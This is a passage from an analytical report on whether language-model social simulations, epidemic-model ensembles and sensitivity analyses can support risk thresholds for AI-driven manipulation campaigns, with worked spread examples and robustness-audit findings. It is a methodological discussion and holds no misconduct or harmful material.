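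A few studies have run such tests. One reproduced the "herd effect" on the discussion site Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later reactions, and found it stronger among the agents than among humans. If the same were true of sharing posts, a simulated campaign would spread further than a real one. Another study, which comes closest to the evidence needed to justify a threshold, compared the spread of information, emotion and attitudes in a simulated social network with data from a real platform. According to Wu and colleagues, the averages matched, but the study did not check whether the variance did or test how much the results depended on the simulation's settings.

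Larooij and Törnberg also found that most studies reported a single run, although the same simulation can turn out differently each time. Cost is one reason. They estimate that a run with 100 agents cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a better one. A modest test of two settings takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model or $100,000 with the better one. (They give half a million dollars for the better model, which does not follow from their prices.) Wu and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 studies they reviewed had varied at least one setting, which may mean that practice is improving, but they chose prominent papers, so their sample probably looks better than the field as a whole.

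### The right pattern from the wrong mechanism

A simulation may match a real population without reproducing the processes that drive people's behaviour. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. Likewise, a simulation may produce polarisation through a process that does not occur among real people.

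One proposed scale rates simulations from 0 to 3. At level 0, agents post and reply on a simulated platform, and the modeller has no outcome in mind. At level 1, the modeller defines a pattern, such as opinions forming two clusters, and the simulation produces it. At level 2, the modeller adds a hypothesis about the cause, for example that the platform's algorithm promotes posts that people already agree with. The modeller also states which part of the program stands for which part of the real world. At level 3, the modeller has evidence for this hypothesis. For example, the modeller might take the agents' starting opinions from a survey, switch off the algorithm and check whether polarisation falls as much as it does in studies of real users.

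Why simulated people act as they do matters most when a simulation is used to predict the effect of a change. Suppose simulated people share a false post because they politely agree with whatever they read, while real people share it to show loyalty to their group. The post might spread equally far in both populations. If the platform then adds a warning label, the simulated people may agree with the label and stop sharing, while the real people continue. The simulation would have predicted the original spread correctly but the label's effect wrongly.

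Zhao and colleagues accept that a model without the right mechanism can still be useful for prediction, as a barometer is, as long as people can check it against outcomes. This exception is little help with AI risk thresholds, because a developer has to decide before release, when there are no outcomes to check, and the new AI model may change how people behave. The case for requiring a plausible mechanism is therefore unusually strong.

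Zhao and colleagues think researchers often offer evidence about agents as if it were evidence about societies. If an agent remembers facts and stays in character, that shows the program works, which would hardly be worth reporting for a traditional agent-based model. However, the scale also has a gap, because any relevant evidence is enough to reach level 3, and Zhao and colleagues let each field decide how much is enough.

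### The distance to a new kind of campaign

The strongest results are for people who react alone to a text in a survey, but forecasting Y also requires estimates of R, d and the differences between communities. Accurate predictions of survey experiments could at best narrow the range for p. Participants in these experiments, like those in persuasion trials, also pay more attention than most social media users.

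Simulations are harder to validate when the threat is new. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes simulations that replicate a known finding from those that explore a new phenomenon, often with no human data for comparison. A simulation of a campaign run by an AI system more persuasive than any before it belongs in the second group. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. Accurately simulating past campaigns would not rule this out, and Wu and colleagues add that many supposed predictions are about events the model may already have read about.

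A convincing test would need forecasts made before the outcome is known. A research team could publish forecasts of how far a few hundred harmless messages will spread on a real platform, then post the messages and measure their spread. Accurate forecasts would be good evidence about m for messages of that kind, but weaker evidence about m for deliberately manipulative messages, which the team could not ethically release as a test.

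### The 2024 election simulation

Puelma Touzel and colleagues ran a mock election, an early simulation built to study AI manipulation. They combined Concordia, a software library for simulating people with language models, and a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the voters' words and choices over one simulated day. Every half hour of that day, each voter reported whom they would vote for and rated how much they liked each candidate from 1 to 10. A run with 20 agents cost about $10.

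In a third run, besides the control and the one with a covert campaigner, every voter started with the belief that only a stable job mattered and the environment did not. From the first step to the last, these voters preferred the candidate who promised jobs. This shows that the agents follow their instructions, but it is weak evidence about real elections. In all three runs, the program also told voters to consider recent events and how these changed their view of each candidate. Real voters often ignore the news, so this instruction may have made the simulated ones too easy to influence.

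Puelma Touzel and colleagues do not report comparing the votes or opinions with human data, and no such data could exist for an election in a fictitious town. They compared the towns of 20 and 100 agents with each other and found broadly similar results, apart from the effect of the covert campaigner. The software can base personalities on a published survey of social values, but they used random personality scores for these runs. They suspect that the voters' initial preference for the environmental candidate reflects a left-leaning bias in the language model, which would give the simulated population the wrong average. On the scale of Zhao and colleagues, the election probably belongs at level 1, which is enough for its stated purpose of demonstrating a tool.

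Simulations have since become more ambitious, and IO Factory (2026) covers whole influence campaigns. Some modellers have also become more careful about where they use language models. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate the market for AI systems and the tests that rank them. Language models make the decisions of companies, funders and regulators, while consumers, the only large human population in the simulation, follow fixed rules. A second version uses rules throughout, so the modellers can see which results depend on the language models. Dave and colleagues still describe validation as an open problem, and they offer their simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

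## Predicting amounts versus ranking scenarios

Few modellers would defend the exact numbers that a social simulation produces. A common defence of the simulation itself is that it only has to put the options in the right order. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can be wrong about the size of an outcome and still right about which of two options is worse, because both runs contain the same errors and these cancel in the comparison.
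2. Many decisions require only the order.
3. So a simulation that nobody has validated can still guide decisions.

In *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, Probert, Nicol and colleagues (2022) argue for ranking interventions in disease outbreaks. The term "hospitalized cases" may refer to different things in two models, which makes their numbers hard to compare. But when a modeller compares two interventions within one model, its hidden assumptions about hospital cases are the same in both runs. Probert and colleagues add that decision-makers want to know the best course of action and rarely ask which model is correct.

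### What cancels and what does not

Chance is the easiest source of error to remove. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) separate the difference between two runs into the real effect of the modeller's change and noise from the random draws. This noise can make a purely beneficial vaccine appear to increase disease. If the two outcomes are X₁ and X₂, the variance of their difference is var(X₁) + var(X₂) − 2cov(X₁, X₂), so the noise shrinks when shared random draws make the outcomes vary together. Starting both runs from the same random seed is not enough, because once one run uses a random number that the other doesn't, all the later numbers may be used for different decisions. Klein and colleagues therefore give each type of decision its own stream of random numbers and each agent a fixed place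 in that stream. In some applications, this cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold.

The mock election used only one run per setting, so it had no protection against this kind of noise. Language-model agents also make the noise harder to remove, because a small change in what an agent reads can change its whole reply, even with the same random draws. The method removes only noise, so if the model's mechanism is wrong, the difference between the runs will still be wrong, even though it is estimated more precisely.

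Some systematic errors cancel too. Suppose a regulator can require one of two safeguards against the campaign in the spread example. Safeguard A cuts R by 20 percent, perhaps by making messages harder to forward. Safeguard B halves the first exposures, S, perhaps by removing half of the campaign's accounts. The lasting changes of belief are then:

With A: S × p × d / (1 − 0.8R)

With B: 0.5 × S × p × d / (1 − R)

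Dividing the first by the second gives 2(1 − R) / (1 − 0.8R). S, p and d cancel, so the regulator could be wrong about each of them by a factor of ten and still choose the better safeguard. The ratio still depends on R, and it equals 1 at R = 0.83. B leaves less harm when R is below that value, and A does when R is above it. The table uses the middle values of p and d.

| R | Y without a safeguard | Y with A | Y with B | Harm removed by A | Harm removed by B |
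|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 16,700 | 10,000 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 27,800 | 25,000 | 44% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 66,700 | 31,300 | 33,300 | 53% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 35,700 | 50,000 | 64% | 50% |

B always removes half of the harm. A weakens every step at which people pass the message on, so its effect compounds and is greatest when the chains are long. The middle case, R = 0.8, is so close to the point where A overtakes B that overestimating R by 5 percent would reverse their order. This error is quite plausible, because simulated Reddit users showed a stronger herd effect than real ones, and a simulation with the same fault could overestimate R and wrongly favour A.

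Other rankings hold at every parameter value. Halving p beats cutting d by a quarter, as in the earlier example, because the ratio of the two outcomes, 0.5 / 0.75, contains no unknown parameters. Cutting R by 20 percent always beats cutting it by 10 percent, because both safeguards do the same thing and one does more of it. Only the size of the advantage depends on R. A ranking can reverse when two safeguards act at different points and their relative effect depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

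A modeller can look for flips in the ranking without any data by repeating the comparison over the whole range of each input, and sensitivity analysis can show which input causes them. But these methods cover only the inputs and mechanisms in the model. Suppose the safeguard that cuts d by a quarter is a fact-check, and that people who read it also share less, so R falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The fact-check then removes 62.5 percent of the harm and beats the safeguard that halves p, although the formula ranked it lower at every parameter value.

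Leaving a mechanism out of a model can even hide the fact that a safeguard does harm. In *Modeling the effect of comprehensive interventions on Ebola virus transmission*, Shen, Xiao and Rong (2015) found that if the effectiveness of isolation is below a certain threshold, isolating patients sooner after their symptoms begin may lead to more infections. A model that assumed perfect isolation would not show this effect.

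### The evidence from epidemic models

The best-known evidence for trusting rankings comes from the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak. Published forecasts of case numbers differed so widely that people questioned whether the models were useful. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, reprogrammed 37 of these models and started each with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. All 37 were compartmental models, which track how many people are susceptible, infected, recovered and so on, without simulating individuals. With no intervention, their projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases.

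Li and colleagues then tried five interventions in every model and assumed that each changed its target by 30 percent. Reducing transmission at funerals led to the fewest cases in 22 of the 37 models and was among the best two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community came first in 10 models and among the best two in 33. Reducing the death rate came first in three, reducing transmission in hospitals in two, and increasing hospitalisation in none. If the rankings had been random, each intervention would have come first in about seven models.

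The agreement is real, but counting models overstates it. Seventeen of the models had no separate groups for hospital patients or for the dead awaiting burial. To simulate safer funerals in these models, Li and colleagues reduced overall transmission by the average share that funerals contributed in the eight models that had both groups. Safer funerals came first in all 17, but because the same average was used for each, this looks more like one result than 17 independent ones. In six of the eight most detailed models, reducing community transmission came first instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their choices here may hamper fair comparison. The models are therefore good evidence for which two interventions are best, but weak evidence for which of the two is better.

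The order also depends on how well each intervention works. If community transmission could be cut by 50 percent while the other interventions stayed at 30 percent, reducing it would rank first in 32 of the 37 models. In the spread example, if safeguard A cut R by only 10 percent, it would remove 47 percent of the harm at R = 0.9, and B would be better. The regulator cannot learn from a simulation of the campaign how large a cut a platform will achieve.

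Li and colleagues also calculated that knowing which model was right when choosing an intervention would reduce cases by 11 percent on average. Knowing the right model structure would achieve 82 percent of this reduction, while knowing only whether the outbreak would be large or small would achieve 12 percent. So the public argument about case numbers mattered little for choosing an intervention. Model structure mattered much more, and it is especially uncertain in social simulations.

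Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024), in *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?*, tested whether models agree more on how scenarios rank than on the amounts they predict. They created 2,091 versions of a simple epidemic model that differed only in how fast the disease spreads and how fast people recover. In each version, they compared cutting transmission by 30 percent, through measures such as masks, with vaccinating about 1 percent of susceptible people per day. Masks were better when each infected person infected few others, and vaccination was better when each infected many. The ranking reversed in the same way as for safeguards A and B.

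When Wade-Malone and colleagues drew six versions at random, at least four agreed on the order in 68 percent of draws. At least four agreed on the number of infections, to within 20 people in a population of 1,000, in only 18 percent of draws. The higher figure for order is weak evidence in favour of rankings, because six coin tosses will produce at least four heads or at least four tails 69 percent of the time. The versions mostly agreed that doing something is better than doing nothing. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), their rankings scored 0.8 on average when "no intervention" was one of the options and 0.19 when it was not.

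Versions with similar parameters scored 0.75 even without that option. Agreement between models may therefore show only that the modellers made similar assumptions. This is a particular worry for simulations built on language models, which learn from much the same text and may agree on a ranking because they share faults such as the average persona.

Where similar versions disagreed about which intervention was better, the two outcomes were close, so choosing the wrong one would have done little harm. The outcomes in the spread example are also close near the value of R where the ranking flips. At R = 0.8, B is better than A by only about 2,800 lasting changes of belief. But the choice can matter much more in reality than in the simulation if the estimate of R is wrong. A regulator who believes that R is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will choose B, even though A is better by about 14,300.

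Wade-Malone and colleagues also examined 14 rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which four to nine teams modelled the same four scenarios. At least three quarters of the models agreed on the rank of the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios in about 70 percent of cases, but on the rank of the two middle scenarios in only 37 and 33 percent of cases. Choosing between two reasonable safeguards is probably more like ranking the middle scenarios for a regulator.

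The most careful exercise of this kind took place early in the pandemic. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 research groups to advise an imaginary US county of about 100,000 people on reopening its non-essential workplaces. The groups used 17 models, some of them agent-based, to compare four options: staying closed for six months, reopening once cases fell to 5 percent of their peak, reopening two weeks after the peak, and reopening at once. For each option they estimated infections, deaths, peak hospitalisations, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days closed. After a first round, the groups discussed anonymous results, cleared up misunderstandings, such as what counted as a day of closure, and ran their models again.

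The combined results ranked the options in the same order for all four health outcomes. Staying closed was best, with a median of 8,527 infections, and reopening at once was worst, with a median of 48,100. The individual models mostly produced the same ranking, although their numbers varied greatly. The main exception was the chance of a new outbreak, for which some models ranked the options differently.

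Shea and colleagues were surprised by the consistency, because nobody knew at the time how well closures worked. It seems less surprising given that the options differed mainly in how long workplaces stayed closed. Nearly any model in which closures reduce contact would put them in the same order, much as it would with a 20 percent cut in R and a 10 percent cut. The exercise provides little evidence that the models could have ranked closures against measures such as masks or testing.

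Shea and colleagues also did not test the ranking against real events. They compared their projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had stayed closed. The median number of deaths in those counties was 48. The projected median was 73, and the middle half of the projections ran from 12 to 228. This is a reasonable result for such an early projection, but the comparison tests only the size of one outcome under one option. To test the ranking, they would also have needed counties that reopened and a way to account for other differences between the counties.

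### Decisions that need more than an order

Ranking the options is enough when a regulator has to choose exactly one, they cost about the same, and only one outcome matters. The choice between safeguards A and B might meet these conditions, but most decisions about AI thresholds don't.

The reopening study shows why a ranking is not enough when several outcomes matter. Ranking the four options by days of closure reverses their order. Choosing between them then means deciding how many infections are worth a day of closure, which requires predicted amounts. Amounts also matter when capacity is limited. Median peak hospitalisations were similar whether the county stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak, but the chance of needing more than the county's 200 hospital beds was 11 percent if it stayed closed and 34 percent if it reopened.

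A model can rank scenarios correctly and still give a seriously misleading forecast of amounts. According to *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, the UK government's scientific advisers projected in December 2021 that COVID-19 deaths would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day if restrictions stayed as they were. Restrictions did not change, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Tighter restrictions would presumably have meant fewer deaths, so the advisers probably ranked the scenarios correctly. But the government had to decide whether tighter restrictions would save enough lives to justify them, and even the lowest projection of deaths was about three times too high.

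Costs matter for safeguards as well. If safeguard A costs three times as much as B, a regulator needs to know how much more harm it prevents. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) returned to Ebola and found that when budgets are tight, uncertainty about how interventions will be carried out matters as much as uncertainty about the disease. A regulator who cannot tell which side of the flip matches reality might also look for a third safeguard that works tolerably well on both.

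Developers might want to rank AI models instead of safeguards, to decide which need the most protection. In the spread example, if S, m and d are the same for every AI model, Y rises in proportion to p, so ranking AI models by simulated harm gives the same order as ranking them by measured persuasion. A developer could get that ranking from the persuasion trial alone. The same is true of more elaborate simulations whenever harm simply rises with persuasiveness.

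A simulation can change the order only if the AI models differ in some other way. Suppose one model changes a belief in 6 percent of exposures and writes messages with R = 0.7, while another changes a belief in only 4 percent but writes messages with R = 0.85. The second model would cause one-third more harm because people pass its messages on more. That would be well worth knowing, but a developer would first have to measure how readily people share each model's messages, and the simulation would then only convert R to m.

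### Why a threshold needs an anchor

A threshold specifies an amount of harm, so a simulation that correctly ranks AI models from least to most harmful doesn't show which ones exceed it. Three ranked models may all be below the limit of 50,000 lasting changes or all above it, and their order would be the same if each caused ten times as many. To place the limit in the ranking, a regulator needs an anchor, meaning at least one AI model whose real harm is known.

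Defenders of rankings can reply that current AI models already provide a reference point. Millions of people use them, and society has apparently tolerated the results. A new model that ranks no higher for risk than a deployed one should therefore be acceptable, even if nobody can say how much harm either would cause.

The EU Code of Practice contains a rule of this type. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that signatories need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that they may also skip independent external evaluation if they can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, and lists comparable benchmark performance as part of the test. The rule is a sensible way to avoid repeating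 work, but it depends on someone having assessed the earlier model properly.

The harm that deployed models do through manipulation is itself unknown. The scarcity of evidence from outside the laboratory could mean that little manipulation happens or that few people have looked for it. Finding that a new model is no worse than the current one is reassuring only if little manipulation happens. Past harm may also be a poor guide to future harm if few people have yet tried to use the deployed model for a large campaign.

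The reply also helps least with new frontier models, where developers most need help. A new model will often be more persuasive than the deployed one and so rank as more harmful, but the ranking does not show whether it would cause slightly more harm or ten times as much.

A stronger version of the reply uses a ratio. Suppose investigators found that a campaign using a deployed model with p = 0.02 had caused 20,000 lasting changes of belief. Then S × m × d would be 1,000,000, and a new model would reach the limit of 50,000 at p = 0.05. One measurement would narrow the range of thresholds from 0.01–0.25 to a single value, and nobody would need to know S, m or d separately. This is probably the most promising way to derive a threshold from a comparison.

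But the calculation assumes that only p changes between the two models. If people also shared the new model's messages more, raising R from 0.8 to 0.85, a p of 0.05 would cause about 67,000 lasting changes and exceed the limit. A cheaper model might also allow a campaign to buy more first exposures. A simulation could help estimate such effects, but the developer would then be relying on it to predict an amount again, and would have to validate it for that purpose. The 20,000 would also be hard to obtain, because investigators can count how often people share a post much more easily than how many still believe it months later.

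An anchor can also drift. If regulators count a new model as "similar" when it is up to 10 percent more harmful than the last, the tenth model after the original could be about 2.6 times as harmful as the original. They could prevent this by comparing every new model with the original, but they would have to remeasure the original's harm periodically because platforms and their users change.

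## How much the output depends on unmeasured parameters

Until investigators have measured the real harm from at least one AI model, a developer who compares a simulation with a threshold has to rely on the simulated amount of harm, which depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of the output. A developer can use it to decide which input to measure first, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating how likely a campaign is to exceed the threshold.

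### Why inputs have to vary together

Changing one input at a time can understate how much the output varies. In the middle case of the spread example, m is 5, p is 0.05, d is 0.2 and Y is 50,000. Moving m across its whole range while holding the other inputs fixed gives values of Y from 20,000 to 100,000. Doing the same with p gives 10,000 to 100,000, and with d gives 25,000 to 125,000. A modeller who used only these results would report that Y lies between 10,000 and 125,000, but Y ranges from 2,000 to 500,000 when all three inputs vary together.

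This method misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, raising m by 1 adds S × p × d lasting changes of belief, which is 1,000 when p and d are at their lowest and 50,000 when they are at their highest. Global sensitivity analysis includes these combinations because it varies all the uncertain inputs together over their ranges.

Its standard measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, set out the definitions. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution and divides the variance of the output, V(Y), among the inputs. For an input xᵢ, the two main indices are:

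First-order index = V[E(Y | xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Total index = E[V(Y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

E stands for an average, and x₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except xᵢ. E(Y | xᵢ) is the average output when xᵢ has a particular value and everything else varies. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone measured xᵢ exactly. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone measured everything except xᵢ, and it includes all the interactions that involve xᵢ. Modellers use first-order indices to decide what to measure. They can fix an input at any plausible value if its total index is close to zero.

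For the spread example, suppose m, p and d are independent and log-uniform over their ranges. Log-uniform means that intervals with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely, so p is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.05 and 0.10.

| Input | First-order index for Y | Total index for Y | Share of the variance of log Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 39% | 56% | 51% |
| m | 20% | 33% | 25% |
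| d | 20% | 33% | 25% |

The first-order indices for Y add up to about 78 percent, and interactions account for the other 22 percent. The total indices add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction counts towards every input involved.

Taking logarithms removes the interactions, because log Y is the sum of log S, log m, log p and log d. For each log-uniform input, the variance of its natural logarithm is (ln r)² / 12, where r is the input's upper limit divided by its lower limit. This gives 0.442 for p, whose limits differ by a factor of 10, and 0.216 each for m and d, whose limits differ by a factor of 5. So p ranks first only because its chosen range is wider.

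An input held fixed in the model gets an index of zero, however uncertain its true value is. The analysis above fixes S at a million. If S could lie anywhere between 100,000 and 10 million, it would account for 67 percent of the variance of log Y, and p's share would fall to 17 percent. A developer who held S fixed would conclude that running more persuasion trials was the best way to reduce the uncertainty, when estimating the reach of real campaigns would reduce it far more.

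### What the analysis costs

A real simulation has no simple formula, so the modeller has to estimate the indices from many runs. The usual procedure starts with two tables of N random sets of input values each. For each of the k inputs, the modeller copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second. Comparing the outputs from the copy and the original shows what happens when only that input changes, across N different combinations of the others. The two tables and k copies require N(k + 2) runs in total. With N = 1,000, three inputs require 5,000 runs and twenty require 22,000.

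Morris screening is an alternative that takes fewer model runs. The modeller picks a random starting point, changes each input in turn by a fixed step and records how much the output changes. Repeating this from r starting points takes r(k + 1) runs for k inputs. The modeller then calculates the average size of each input's effect and the standard deviation of that effect. A large average means that the input matters. A large standard deviation means that its effect depends on the starting point, either because the input interacts with others or because its effect is nonlinear. The method changes only one input at a time, but it can detect interactions because it does so from many starting points.

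According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), Morris originally used three or four starting points, and later authors have discussed 10 to 50. With ten starting points, a simulation with twenty inputs needs 210 runs. The results are coarser than Sobol indices, but *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites evidence that screening methods of this kind agree well with the total Sobol index.

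The difference matters for language-model agents, which are expensive to run. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a run with 100 agents costs $5 to $100. At those prices, the Sobol analysis of twenty inputs would cost $110,000 to $2.2 million, and Morris screening would cost about $1,000 to $21,000. Both would cost more if the modeller repeated each setting to average out chance. A full analysis would be expensive for an academic group, but a company deciding whether to release a frontier model could afford it, so cost is not a good reason for such a company to skip it.

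### Probabilities built on guessed ranges

With the same distributions, Y has about a 32 percent chance of exceeding 50,000. This seems to be the probability needed to turn a harm limit into a full risk threshold. The table shows how it shifts when the modeller changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Chance that Y exceeds 50,000 |
|---|---|
| Original ranges, independent and log-uniform | 32% |
| Upper limit of p is 0.05 instead of 0.10 | 17% |
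| Upper limit of m is 20 instead of 10 | 46% |
| All values of R between 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely | 25% |
| m and p always rise and fall together | 38% |

Lowering the upper limit of p from 0.10 to 0.05, without any new measurement, nearly halves the probability. It also changes the ranking of the inputs, since m, p and d now each account for a third of the variance of log Y. The fourth row keeps the range of R and changes only the shape of its distribution. Puy and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of distributions can overturn the ranking of inputs in a sensitivity analysis.

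If a regulator allowed at most a 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit, a developer could comply by arguing that no campaign post changes more than one mind in twenty. The argument may be right, but the regulator would be judging an opinion about p presented as a simulation result.

Measuring p would provide evidence for changing the probability. If trials of real campaign posts showed that p was 0.02, the chance of exceeding 50,000 would fall to about 9 percent, while a p of 0.05 would raise it to 50 percent. These figures would still depend on the guessed ranges of m and d, but they would involve much less guesswork.

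Even the original 32 percent only describes how a modeller has spread belief over possible parameter values, some of which may never occur. It does not mean that 32 of every 100 campaigns would exceed the limit. A limit of one campaign in a hundred depends on how campaigns differ, and a range that expresses ignorance contains no information about that.

A developer can report a more defensible result by stating when Y exceeds 50,000 instead of estimating the probability that it does. With a million first exposures, Y exceeds 50,000 exactly when m × p × d exceeds 0.05. This holds for any parameter ranges, as long as the formula is right. Other people can then argue about which combinations are plausible, and the developer cannot hide a favourable guess in the choice of distribution.

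### The CovidSim analysis

The best-documented example of this problem in policy comes from CovidSim, the agent-based epidemic model from Imperial College London that influenced the UK government's decision to suppress COVID-19 in March 2020. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) counted 940 input parameters. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in simulating COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues varied 60 of the 940 in exploratory rounds and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution, with limits from data or expert knowledge, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. To save runs, they sampled an input more finely only if the output responded to it.

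The three most influential parameters were how far social distancing reduced contacts, how long infected people took to isolate themselves, and the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Together they accounted for about 50 percent of the variance in cumulative deaths in the scenario with stricter controls and 67 percent in the other. Interactions between parameters accounted for no more than 10 to 20 percent. The latent period mattered mostly at the start, so for most of the simulated epidemic the largest uncertainties concerned human behaviour rather than the virus. Most inputs to a simulated influence campaign also concern human behaviour.

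Edeling and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty grew from input to output. They calculated each quantity's relative uncertainty by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. The average for the inputs was about 0.2. For predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the other, so the model roughly tripled the relative uncertainty in the stricter scenario and doubled it in the other. The spread example also roughly doubles it.

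The stricter controls led to far fewer deaths but made the prediction less certain relative to its size. Imperial's original report gave 8,700 deaths for this scenario. Once the inputs varied, the average was nearly twice as high, with a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as first reported. Safeguards against manipulation could likewise lower the expected harm while leaving a small chance of a very large campaign.

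Edeling and colleagues point out that this matters most when a decision depends on a hard limit, such as the number of intensive care beds. A single run may stay below the limit even when accounting for the model's uncertainty would show a substantial chance of exceeding it. Similarly, a developer who runs a campaign simulation with best-guess inputs and reports a result of 40,000 may miss a substantial chance of exceeding the risk threshold.

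Their analysis probably understates the uncertainty. They left about 880 parameters at their standard values, some because they were irrelevant and others as a matter of judgement. They also fixed the basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune) within each scenario, although the output was very sensitive to the choice of scenario.

### Choices that have no range

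A simulation with language-model agents has numerical inputs like those of CovidSim, but it also depends on how the modeller writes things down. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices matter, using four language models and 30 runs for each setting.

Ye and colleagues first simulated a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told every agent that it was a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, and wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

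When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about as large in Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the program displayed the game's history had little effect. Describing defection in moral terms, as exploiting the other player, tended to increase cooperation.

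Slight differences in wording probably don't explain the gap between the paragraph and the bullet list. The bullet list gave agents a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", which the paragraph did not, but the table contained the same phrase, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost as often with the table as with the paragraph. This result comes from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more extensive study that the same team published in October 2026. It reports cooperation rates of 98.2 percent with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the bullet list. DeepSeek's rate again differed by only about 1 point between these two formats, but by nearly 8 points between the paragraph and the table. A model that seems insensitive to format may therefore just not have been tested with a format that affects it.

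Tests on single agents do not show how much a format will matter in a group, because interaction can magnify or hide the format's effect. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents that followed fixed rules, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed it by 59 points against fixed opponents, but by only 1 point between agents.

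The second simulation is closer to an influence campaign. A hundred agents with fixed views on AI regulation spent 15 rounds on a simulated social network, where they could post, repost, reply or do nothing. In May, Ye and colleagues reported these results for GPT-5.2:

- When the initial network had few links between like-minded agents, 46 percent of interactions were between agents on the same side. With somewhat more such links, the figure was 54 percent.
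- Giving the best-connected positions to supporters or to opponents of regulation changed the strength of the echo chamber on one measure but not on the other. Most interactions stayed within one side in every case.
- Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions within one side from 54 to 57 percent.
- Making agents active more often, or letting them remember four rounds instead of two, had no significant effect.

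In the October study, making agents active more often now had a significant effect in all four language models, but showing more posts no longer had one in GPT-5.2. A longer memory mattered in every model except GPT-5.2. The study compared runs that shared a random seed, which removes some of the noise and may explain why it detected more effects. It would not explain why the effect of showing more posts shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.6. Ye and colleagues had warned in May that a null result does not establish robustness, and their follow-up supports the warning.

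The October study also tested two formats for the agents' descriptions in this network. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 percent of matched decisions, but chose the same person to interact with in only 55 percent. In a simulated campaign, changing the format could therefore alter who receives a message, and so alter R, even if the agents' types of action barely changed.

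These choices are hard to include in a Sobol analysis because they have no natural range. Unlike the latent period of a virus, which has a true value that data can narrow down, a format such as a bullet list has no counterpart in a real person, so there is no true format to measure and no complete list of formats to sample from. A modeller could give each format an equal probability, but the result would depend on which formats were on the list. For example, the average cooperation rate is 73 percent across the paragraph, the table and the bullet list but 61 percent without the table, and neither figure describes anything outside the simulation.

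It seems better to report the result for each format separately. Suppose one format led to R = 0.75 in a simulated campaign and another to R = 0.85. In the middle case, the two values of Y would fall on opposite sides of the limit, and the developer could choose the format that permits release. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the list of formats beforehand and using the worst result. Ye and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers register the alternatives, and the criterion a claim must meet to survive, before they see any results.

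### How strong an audit each claim needs

Ye and colleagues call such a set of tests a robustness audit, and argue that a claim should be no stronger than the audit behind it. They distinguish three levels of claim:

1. An exploratory probe generates hypotheses or illustrates a possible dynamic. The researchers should show that the result does not come from a single prompt, random seed or language model.
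2. A mechanism claim says why an outcome occurs, for example that recommendation algorithms cause polarisation. It needs stronger checks, covering how the researchers describe the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way of measuring the outcome.
3. A policy or intervention claim evaluates a safeguard or a policy. It needs the strongest audit, because readers may take simulated effects for reliable predictions.

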